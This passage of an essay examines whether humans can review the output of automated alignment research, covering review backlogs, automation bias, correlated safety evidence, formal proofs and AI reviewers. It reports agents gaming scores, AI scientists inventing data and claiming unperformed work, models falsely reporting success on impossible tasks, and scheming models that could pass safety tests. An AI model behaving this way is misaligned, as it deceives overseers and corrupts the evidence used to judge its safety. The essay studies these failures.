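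Records of what scientists do show something similar. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking it to clarify, check or revise its answer, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. The messages don't show how often the scientists checked an answer elsewhere, for example by running the code or looking up a reference.

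Gusev and Bernal Neira's own project produced a much larger backlog. Their coding agents' output amounts to 45 potential papers and eight proposed programmes of laboratory work, with almost 1,700 pages of drafts. Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. Assuming three working days to check each of the 53 items, a full review would take

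53 × 3 = 159 working days

or more than seven months of one person's time. The agents had worked for a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month. Three days is an assumption, and Gusev and Bernal Neira think it more likely too short than too long.

Their agents could have produced even more, but the subscriptions capped how much the agents could do. The researchers estimate that most of the elapsed time went on waiting for the caps to reset. Paying for a larger allowance would have lengthened the backlog without adding checked results, because review limited how much of the output the researchers could vouch for.

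Much of the output from other automated projects has also gone unread. ScientistTwo, a system that writes research papers, generated 86 papers, and human reviewers read 33 of them.

Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that making researchers into full-time reviewers would help. Producing a result used to take months, so nobody could sign more work than they understood. Now a person can approve far more than they have read, and their signature doesn't show whether they read it. If careers depended on the number of reviews, the system would fill up with approvals from reviewers who had not read the work.

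Conferences can expand their review capacity quickly for a while. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the organisers tripled the committee that oversees reviewing to 28,000 members. After they removed papers that broke the rules, 22,977 remained, and each received at least two human reviews and one from an AI system. That is about 46,000 human reviews, or 1.6 per committee member, compared with almost five if the committee had stayed the same size.

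By this measure, the number of reviewers grew faster than the number of submissions. But the tripling of the committee doesn't show how experienced the new members were, and Verma notes that most peer reviewers are early-career researchers working unpaid. If submissions doubled again, AAAI would also need another large round of recruitment. The rise in submissions is only an indirect measure of AI-run research, since the field has grown and many authors use AI only to help with writing.

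### Other possible limits

Even if reviewers had unlimited time, several other shortages could slow AI-run research, including a shortage of good evaluations. Computers scored the methods in Anthropic's two experiments, but people first had to choose the problems and build the scoring. Building an evaluation takes roughly the same time however many methods it scores, whereas review takes more time with every result. If researchers spent 400 hours building and testing the benchmarks for one kind of failure, that would be 2.5 hours per method for 160 methods, or 15 minutes per method for 1,600.

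The amount of human work is not entirely fixed, because people have to repair the scoring each time agents find a new way to cheat, as they did in April. The limit may therefore be the number of people who can turn a vague worry, such as whether a model is hiding its goals, into a score that agents can't easily game.

Research judgement may also be scarce. Favaro and Clark think Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in choosing what to work on. They tested its judgement on real sessions in which Anthropic researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem. For 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour, they gave several models the record up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher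 had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64 per cent.

Improving on a known mistake is a weak test, and on another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Favaro and Clark count deciding which results to trust as part of research judgement, which makes judgement hard to separate from review. If AI improved at this kind of judgement, the shortages of judgement and review might ease together.

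OpenAI's September report contains some evidence that computing power is a limit. In August 2026 the company moved work on its Astra models into more secure environments, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59 per cent in the following week. Researchers used more computing power on other models instead, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. They evidently had more experiments waiting than computers to run them on. But starting an experiment now takes very little of a person's time, so they may still have lacked time to study the results.

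Some experiments are slow however many people or computers are available. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents could propose research in catalysis, but nobody has run the experiments, which require a laboratory. In alignment, finding out whether a safety method still works after six months of use takes six months. A two-year project that includes such a test can go at most four times faster, even if everything else becomes instant. Reviewers would have plenty of time to read during those six months.

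Finally, the limit may be institutional. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), challenges the assumption that alignment research will become more productive as fast as AI becomes more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters who accept that assumption expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that structural barriers hold the research back more than a lack of intelligence does, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity.

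A more capable model would not have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose managers kept turning down its requests for chips. Review also depends on the organisation, which has to train reviewers, give them time and let them stop a project. More capable models could still have a large effect. On the scored problems in Anthropic's experiments, Claude's agents beat the human baselines without any new institution. But someone has to decide whether to use the agents' methods, and a company that wants to release a model quickly may not wait for that decision.

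### Can filtering replace reading?

Jan Leike proposes compensating for weak judgement by having agents try many ideas, then filter and replicate the findings. He adds in *Alignment is not solved* that decisions requiring research taste take up only a small fraction of his team's alignment research time, so automating the engineering would help greatly even if people kept making those decisions.

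Filtering can reduce the time needed for review. Reading only the top three papers for each failure in the August experiment would mean reading 30 papers. At two hours a paper, that would take 60 hours instead of 3,202, and ten people could finish in a week if each set aside one day. Review need not be the limit on work like this, as long as the scores identify the right papers.

Replication removes results that were only lucky. Suppose that all 1,601 methods were useless but each had a 5 per cent chance of looking good in a test. About 80 would look good the first time, four of those would do so again in a second test, and probably none would survive a third. But a method that looks good because it exploits a flaw in the benchmark will look good every time, so someone has to notice the flaw another way.

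Without a score, filtering results takes judgement. Leike lists areas of alignment research where people can already measure progress, including weak-to-strong training and automated audits of model behaviour. Elsewhere, he suggests that researchers write marking criteria, have agents optimise for them and refine them until they are hard to cheat. Each refinement requires someone to look at what the agents produced and work out why a high-scoring result is bad. This is still human review, but one good correction could improve the marking of thousands of later results.

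One reader of the essay objected that science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The reader added that researchers use judgement throughout a project, in choices such as what to plot or which pattern to mention, so people can't check only the parts that need judgement. If the agents that select the interesting findings share the blind spots of the agents that produced them, the 30 papers they pass on to people may be the wrong ones.

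Leike expects people to be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment research is their own field. This answers the worry that the work will be too difficult, but people also need time to read it and enough practice to keep their skills. Selsam writes that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models. Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, give some support to the claim about ability. Developers in these experiments learned a new programming library with or without AI help. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the library's concepts, reading code and finding faults in it, and on average they were not significantly faster.

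## Which errors get past reviewers as output grows?

Leaving work unread does little harm if someone soon notices its mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in automated alignment research, the most serious mistakes could go unnoticed even after careful review, and even if no agent intends harm. They worry that research could look convincing but contain undetected errors, leading a developer to confidently deploy a misaligned AI. They set aside sabotage by a scheming agent and cases where people and agents know they have failed to align the next model.

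The developer's confidence in the next agent comes from the overall safety assessment of that agent, which may be a formal document, a risk report or one person's judgement. A useful assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If developers put the risk of scheming at 1 per cent for each of 100 agents, about one of them should be scheming. When the next agent will do alignment research, developers also have to estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the agent after it.

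An assessment that combines studies can fail because one of them is wrong, for example if a test of honesty measures something else. It can also fail when every study is right, if the people or agents combining them overestimate how much they add up to. Both kinds of failure come from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Experts tend to be wrong in the same direction on these tasks, so consulting more experts doesn't help.

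### Errors that reviewers tend to miss

Human researchers make mistakes too, but AI mistakes may be harder to find. One reason is that developers train models partly on human approval, and human judges can mark down only the errors they notice.

Suppose an agent's papers contain 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90 per cent, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 per cent. The reviewers find 50 errors and miss 50. Suppose training then removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, leaving 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. Reviewers now find 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 errors and miss 41. The number they find has fallen by 82 per cent, but the number they miss by only 18 per cent.

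The papers have improved, but by much less than the reviewers would think. Training could also teach an agent to present its errors more persuasively instead of removing them, which could increase the number that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. Testers can easily catch these cases because they know the tasks are impossible, but they don't know whether an open research question can be answered.

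Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent that builds a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could infer from the name that it is being tested and behave well. Renaming the file fixes the problem once someone has noticed it, but other clues are harder to notice. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle features of its style, so wording that looks ordinary to a human reader might also reveal the test.

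The arguments may eventually become too hard for people to judge. A method for aligning a superintelligence might depend on concepts that people lack, or on rules of thumb that an AI learned from more data than anyone could read. This is a worry about future systems, since people could follow the methods that Anthropic's agents found in April.

Errors can also spread from one project to many. People devised the performance gap recovered, the measure those agents optimized, but later agents may devise their own measures. If such a measure has a hidden flaw, every method that scores well on it may share that flaw.

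### What a polished paper can hide

The best evidence about hidden errors comes from "AI scientists", systems that take a project from an idea to a finished paper. Most work on general machine learning or other sciences rather than alignment.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects a sequence of coloured shapes, so the systems could not have seen it in training. They deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples. With 30 per cent mislabelled, a legitimate method should score about 70 per cent at most.

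One Agent Laboratory run reported a result of 71 per cent, but its code shows that it used only part of the test data, which the paper did not disclose. In another run, the system made up a dataset to save time and did not disclose that either. The AI Scientist v2 also used partial or invented data in several runs. Neither system trained on the test data, but both chose which experiments to report partly by their test results, favouring those with strong test results even when the training results were weak.

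Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to find such faults. The auditor was right 51 per cent of the time with only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74 per cent of the time with the code and logs as well. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) gives later figures from the same line of work, 53.7 per cent from the paper alone and 81.5 per cent with the extra material. An expert human might do better than this auditor with only the paper, but no reader can find a change of dataset that the paper never mentions.

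Newer and more capable agents have the same problem. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine agents each wrote all 15 follow-up papers. A judge with access to the code and logs failed 114 of the 135 papers for integrity. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had never done. Many papers had more than one fault.

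GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none. A single failed item was enough to fail a paper. The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, which may have favoured its own work. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had another company's model regrade 30 of the papers. It passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, so the exact failure rate depends heavily on the judge, but it ranked the groups of agents from different companies in the same order.

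The agents' own checks often missed the faults. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 papers and found that in 58 of them the agent had accepted a limited check as proof of something broader. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script ran them at only one. The agent then built its completeness check from the list in that script, so the check reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

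Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A reviewer who searches the files for such a number will find it and may wrongly conclude that the claim is sound. In this sample, a simple search would have accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers.

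Errors can also get past reviewers who rerun the code. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) audited 96 projects from one automated research system. In 33 of them, rerunning the experiments reproduced the reported numbers, but eight of those 33 had other faults, such as code that did not follow the method in the paper. One paper credited an improvement to a technique that the code did not use. Anyone who built on that paper would start from the wrong idea, even though its headline figure was real.

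Reviewers often lack the material for such an audit. Shen and colleagues had to exclude another 92 projects because data, code or reports were missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems and found that 83 per cent had publicly released code, but only 38 per cent had publicly released the logs or random seeds (the starting values for random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

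A careful reviewer with the code and logs could find most of these faults. Anthropic's August monitors already checked for the most common one, a mismatch between code and paper. The audits are therefore good evidence that reading papers is not enough, but they provide little evidence about the errors that most concern Bowkis and colleagues. An agent can run an experiment exactly as described, report every number correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about a more capable model, and nothing in the code or logs would show the error.

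### Reviewers in a hurry

More research means more errors in total, even if the error rate stays the same. Bowkis and colleagues add that pressure to review a large volume quickly makes people more likely to miss them. They draw on research into automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting contradictory information.

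Most of the experiments come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of very experienced readers from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

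Training people to be critical of AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3 per cent on average, while those with error-free advice scored 84.9. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

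*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, tested the effect of time pressure more directly. Medical experts used AI support to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and judge whether it was above 25 per cent. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), they abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice, and in 29 they corrected a wrong judgement by following good advice. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make their estimates less accurate when they did. The sample was too small to support more than descriptive statistics.

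The strength of automation bias seems to depend on how hard the advice is to check. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed earlier studies and found the bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. They linked it to the mental effort a decision demands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort.

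Reviewing research has both features. Research is hard to verify, and a reviewer who doubts an experiment may have to spend hours reading code or rerunning it, whereas approving it takes seconds. But none of these studies tested reviewers of research papers, who may have more time than a doctor in an experiment and can ask colleagues for help. The evidence suggests that hurried reviewers will let more errors through, but it doesn't show how many more.

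### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if reviewers caught every error in every paper, the safety assessment could still be badly wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

The odds show how much this matters. Suppose the developer starts with even odds that the agent is safe, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the developer can multiply the evidence:

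3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

Now suppose that all ten rest on one assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, the results say nothing about the agent and are equally likely either way. Call the probability of getting these ten results from a safe agent L, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same whether or not the assumption is true. A scheming agent would produce them with probability L/59,049 if the assumption is true and L if it is false. The odds in favour of "safe" are then

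L / (0.9 × L/59,049 + 0.1 × L) ≈ 10 to 1

The estimated chance that the agent is scheming has risen from about 1 in 59,000 to 1 in 11, although the papers' only mistake is the assumption they share.

| Papers favouring "safe" | Odds if independent | Odds if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
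| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The first three papers provide most of the value, and a thousand more would never raise the odds above 10 to 1. Agents that can write a paper in minutes could therefore add a lot of evidence without making the conclusion much more certain. Testing the assumption would help far more. An experiment that cut the chance that it is false from 10 to 1 per cent would raise the odds from the same ten papers to about 100 to 1.

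The real odds could also be worse than 10 to 1. Suppose each paper has a 75 per cent chance of favouring "safe" if the agent is safe and a 25 per cent chance if it is scheming, but a false assumption makes every paper favour "safe" regardless. Ten favourable results then give odds of

(0.9 × 0.75¹⁰ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.25¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 1.5 to 1

A sound method would rarely give ten favourable results in a row, so such a record is a sign that the method may be broken.

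Human researchers and reviewers share assumptions and biases, but copies of one model also share blind spots. Some links between papers are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are not. Papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair of them is independent. The links can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

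Combining fewer papers would make the links between them easier to track. But if an agent chooses the few that matter most, people have to trust its choice. Some safety engineers use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that attach probabilities to each link, to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think such techniques may help, but a diagram can include only the links that someone has thought of.

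Scalable oversight doesn't yet solve this problem either. Debate between AI systems, for example, assumes that a claim holds if every step of the argument for it does. But a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that may depend on one another, and current methods can't do this satisfactorily.

### Can later research correct the errors?

Bowkis and colleagues accept the reply that human research is also full of errors, yet science makes progress. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because researchers could test their ideas and replace the ones that failed. Researchers correct errors less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

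Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can rely on this process, because people may discover a mistake in a safety assessment only after the developer has deployed a misaligned AI. If that AI can cause a catastrophe or prevent people from correcting it, researchers won't have the chance to publish a better assessment.

The reply is much stronger for current models. When a chatbot flatters its users or invents facts, people notice and the developer can train the next version differently. Misaligned behaviour in today's models is often easy to catch, because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Researchers learn something about their methods from each release. They would learn much less from a scheming model that behaved well until it had the power to act, because its good behaviour would look like evidence that their methods had worked.

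Another reply is Leike's argument that researchers can already measure progress on many alignment problems. Anthropic's August experiment supports this for failures that people can provoke and recognise, such as inventing facts or obeying hidden instructions. The reply is less convincing for scheming, since a model hiding its goals could do well on the same tests. A good score on a weaker model also doesn't show how a stronger one will behave.

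Leike agrees that agents with the same blind spots are a concern, but he expects that for some time people will still evaluate the important results, notice recurring errors and change the agents' instructions. People can do this only if they know which results are important and recognise the errors. He also thinks that most of the small judgement calls in a research project matter little, which is plausible for choices such as how to lay out a chart.

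Developers might also train agents to make better judgements. More human feedback would not be enough, because people would be rewarding the same mistaken judgements. Bowkis and colleagues consider training agents on a related task that people can grade, in the hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then have to design a better one. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent may learn little about honesty. And no one can confirm that the skill has carried over without some other way to judge the new test.

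Nobody can count undetected errors directly, but researchers can plant errors and count how many of them reviewers find. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide mistakes in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The exercise would show which kinds of review miss which errors, at least among the mistakes the first team thinks to plant.

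## Can scores, proofs and AI reviewers do the checking?

If people can't read everything that agents produce, machines have to do some of the checking. A team can score results automatically, ask for formal proofs, or have other AI systems review the work. All of these can keep pace with the agents, but each leaves something for people to judge.

### Automatic scores

When a task is graded by its outcome, people judge the test once instead of judging every method. Anthropic runs one such test whenever it releases a model. The model gets a program that trains a small AI system and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times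 faster. Nobody has to understand the rewritten programs to compare them, because they can be run through the checks and timed.

Automated checking works best when the computer measures exactly what people want. Ding and colleagues give the example of AlphaTensor, an AI system that looks for ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps. It accepts only algebraically valid methods, so every method that passes is correct. A deception benchmark matches what people want much less closely, because they want a model that doesn't deceive them in any situation, and the benchmark covers only the situations its designers wrote down.

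Designing the test therefore becomes the hard part, instead of judging methods. In Anthropic's April experiment, the researchers had to keep fixing the scoring because the agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted.

A test also has to be stricter when fewer of the methods work. Suppose 10 methods in 1,000 work, and the test passes all of them along with 2 per cent of the rest. About 20 bad methods pass, so two-thirds of the methods that pass are bad. If 100 of the 1,000 worked, the same test would pass 18 bad ones, which would be only 15 per cent of the methods that passed.

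Computers can also rerun published experiments, which human reviewers rarely have time to do. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Automated reruns would expose invented numbers, but not a paper that credits its improvement to a technique missing from its code, like the one Shen and colleagues found in their audit.

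A weak check does the most harm when a system uses its own results to choose its next experiment, because an error can then affect everything that follows. Ding and colleagues identified nine systems that work this way. Seven checked their work only through mechanical reruns, and the developers of an eighth claimed a check that no outsider had confirmed. The ninth, which predates agents built on language models, had external validation. These counts are approximate, because the people classifying the systems agreed less often about autonomy than about simpler facts such as whether the code was public.

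### Formal proofs

Mathematics has a much stricter kind of automatic check. A proof assistant such as Lean provides a precise language for stating theorems and writing proofs. Human authors skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a Lean proof must include every step, however trivial. Lean starts from a few axioms (statements assumed without proof) and accepts a step only if a fixed set of logical rules allows it.

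Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing such proofs because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of getting past it. Like an oracle's list of allowed answers, this protection does not depend on the AI's motives and does not weaken as the AI gets smarter.

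The largest Lean proof so far is of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into an intensive check, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles spent a year trying to fix it. The corrected proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long.

In 2026, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. The agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person reading one line every ten seconds would need about 18 working years to read it all. To know that the theorem is true, people need to read only its statement and the definitions it uses.

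Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on a human-led formalization of the same theorem, expects such tools to find errors in the existing literature and make it easier to check mathematics written by AI. Anthropic still wants a readable explanation with each formal proof, since a mathematician can learn very little about why a theorem is true from 13 million lines of Lean.

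Lean can also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Suppose an agent has to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If its file defines "prime" to mean any positive whole number, the proof takes a line or two and Lean accepts it. An agent could also add the result it needs as an extra axiom. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) warns newcomers against trusting an AI's proof just because it passes Lean, and recommends keeping the theorem statements in separate files and using tools that compare the finished proof with them. Anthropic similarly used a comparison program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library, and its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

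### Proofs about software

A formal statement can also describe what a program will do. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such work used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

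The project began with existing "fuzz tests", which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. These tests can try only some of the possible inputs, because the number of inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. The project turned the tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that the compiled program would not crash on any input under 64 MB.

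The proofs total about 180 million lines, as Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Trying to prove that a program can't crash also reveals cases where it can. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

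People still need to know exactly what the proofs cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 places where the tests call the libraries, running on a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system. These proofs rule out crashes, but a library that passes could still return wrong answers. OpenNET also describes a stronger result, a proof that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. People can rely on that proof only if someone checks that the formal version of the standard matches the written one.

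In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the main constraint becomes writing the specification and modelling the system. They discuss an experiment by Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software toolkits into formal models. He got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real, but point out that a proof about a model of the code doesn't show that the code itself is correct.

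### Why alignment has few theorems

Kulkarni (2026) notes in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* that machine-checked proofs give the strongest assurance of correctness but require a problem that can be formalized in a proof assistant. Some alignment claims can be. For example, the counterfactual oracle relies on proper scoring rules, and it is a theorem that these reward a forecaster most for reporting its true expectation. But the design also needs training to produce an oracle that cares about this score, and nobody knows how to state that as a theorem about a real neural network.

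The same problem affects the claims that matter most in a safety assessment. To prove that a model will never deceive its users, researchers would first have to define deception in terms of the model's parameters and outputs. The definition would have to separate lies from mistakes, which depends on what the model believes, and cover true but misleading statements, which depends on what the listener will infer. Researchers would also have to describe every situation the model might face. Writing such a definition is a fuzzy task, and if the definition were wrong, even a valid proof would give people false confidence.

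Formal proof is more promising for the software around the agents. A team might prove that an agent's code can't read the hidden test data, or that only the scoring program can write to the leaderboard. These are precise claims about ordinary programs, although they are harder to prove than the claim that a library doesn't crash. Such proofs would strengthen the barriers around research agents, but they would not show whether the research is right.

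### AI reviewers at a conference

Most research claims are written in ordinary prose, which a proof checker can't verify but another AI system can at least read. In the largest trial of AI reviewing so far, each of the 22,977 fully reviewed papers at the 2026 AAAI conference received a clearly labelled AI review.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story (how it sets up the problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The system could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then wrote a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations. The whole job took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper.

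The organisers surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, each rating a review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews got higher average ratings than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They got lower ratings on the other three because respondents thought they more often dwelt on minor issues, made technical errors and gave unhelpful suggestions. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. People chose whether to respond, so the ratings may not represent everyone at the conference.

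Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted errors. One AI model inserted 783 errors into published papers, one at a time, and another judged whether each review found the error. For comparison, a model reviewed the same papers with a single prompt.

| Type of planted error | Number | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
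| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The system was weakest on significance, which is also where people found its judgement poor. The stage devoted to significance caught 53 per cent of the significance faults, but the final review mentioned only 45 per cent. Biswas and colleagues did not give the altered papers to human reviewers, so the test doesn't show whether people would have found more.

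A finding from an AI reviewer is much easier to use than a clean report. If the reviewer says that an equation on page 6 has the wrong sign, someone can check it in minutes. A report of no serious errors gives people nothing to check. Suppose that half of all papers contain one serious error, and that a reviewer finds it 64 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Among papers with a clean report, the share with a serious error is

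(0.5 × 0.36) / (0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5) ≈ 26 per cent

That is lower than 50 per cent, but still far too high for a study that a developer relies on to release a new model.

### AI reviewers against paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The 124 manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. The experts wrote 134 reviews between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

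Claude Opus 4.8 wrote new reviews of the same manuscripts under two conditions. In one, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged each pair of reviews without being told which was which. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

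King and Worthington report that the AI reviews won between 87 and 100 per cent of the comparisons, both overall and in each of seven areas such as methods and use of sources. The main overall ranking used only the two reviews, but Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it could also see the manuscript. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews, and no fabricated sources.

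An AI judge may favour the way AI systems write, so King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their lead, even when the comparison was limited to reviews of similar length. Three former journal editors also judged ten of the pairs each, without knowing that an AI had written one of the reviews, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (Turner 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). The editors' choices are the best evidence that the lead isn't just due to bias in AI judges, although they cover only ten pairs.

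Critics have found weaknesses in the comparison. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) reports that an AI model produced the list of areas for judging the reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) adds that editors who have not read a manuscript closely can't judge how deep a review goes. It also cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors have read their own papers closely, but they may prefer reviewers who ask for less work.

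Other comparisons give mixed results. King and Worthington cite two from 2026. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors of a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews came from AI, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria across 40 manuscripts. For *CMU Paper Reviewer*, expert scientists judged each point in each review individually. GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the best-rated human reviewer on 48.6 per cent of papers.

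These studies make it plausible that a good AI review is now about as useful to an author as a good human one, but helping an author is a different job from deciding whether to trust a result. rapidPeer reviewers were meant to help authors improve their drafts, and King and Worthington did not measure whether the revised papers were better. They and the AAAI organisers gave the AI only the manuscript. In tests by Luo and colleagues, an AI auditor with only the paper did no better than chance at detecting whether an agent had misreported its experiment.

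### Anthropic's code reviewer

Code reviewers don't have that problem, because they can see what they are judging. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. Anthropic tested the tool on old changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot.

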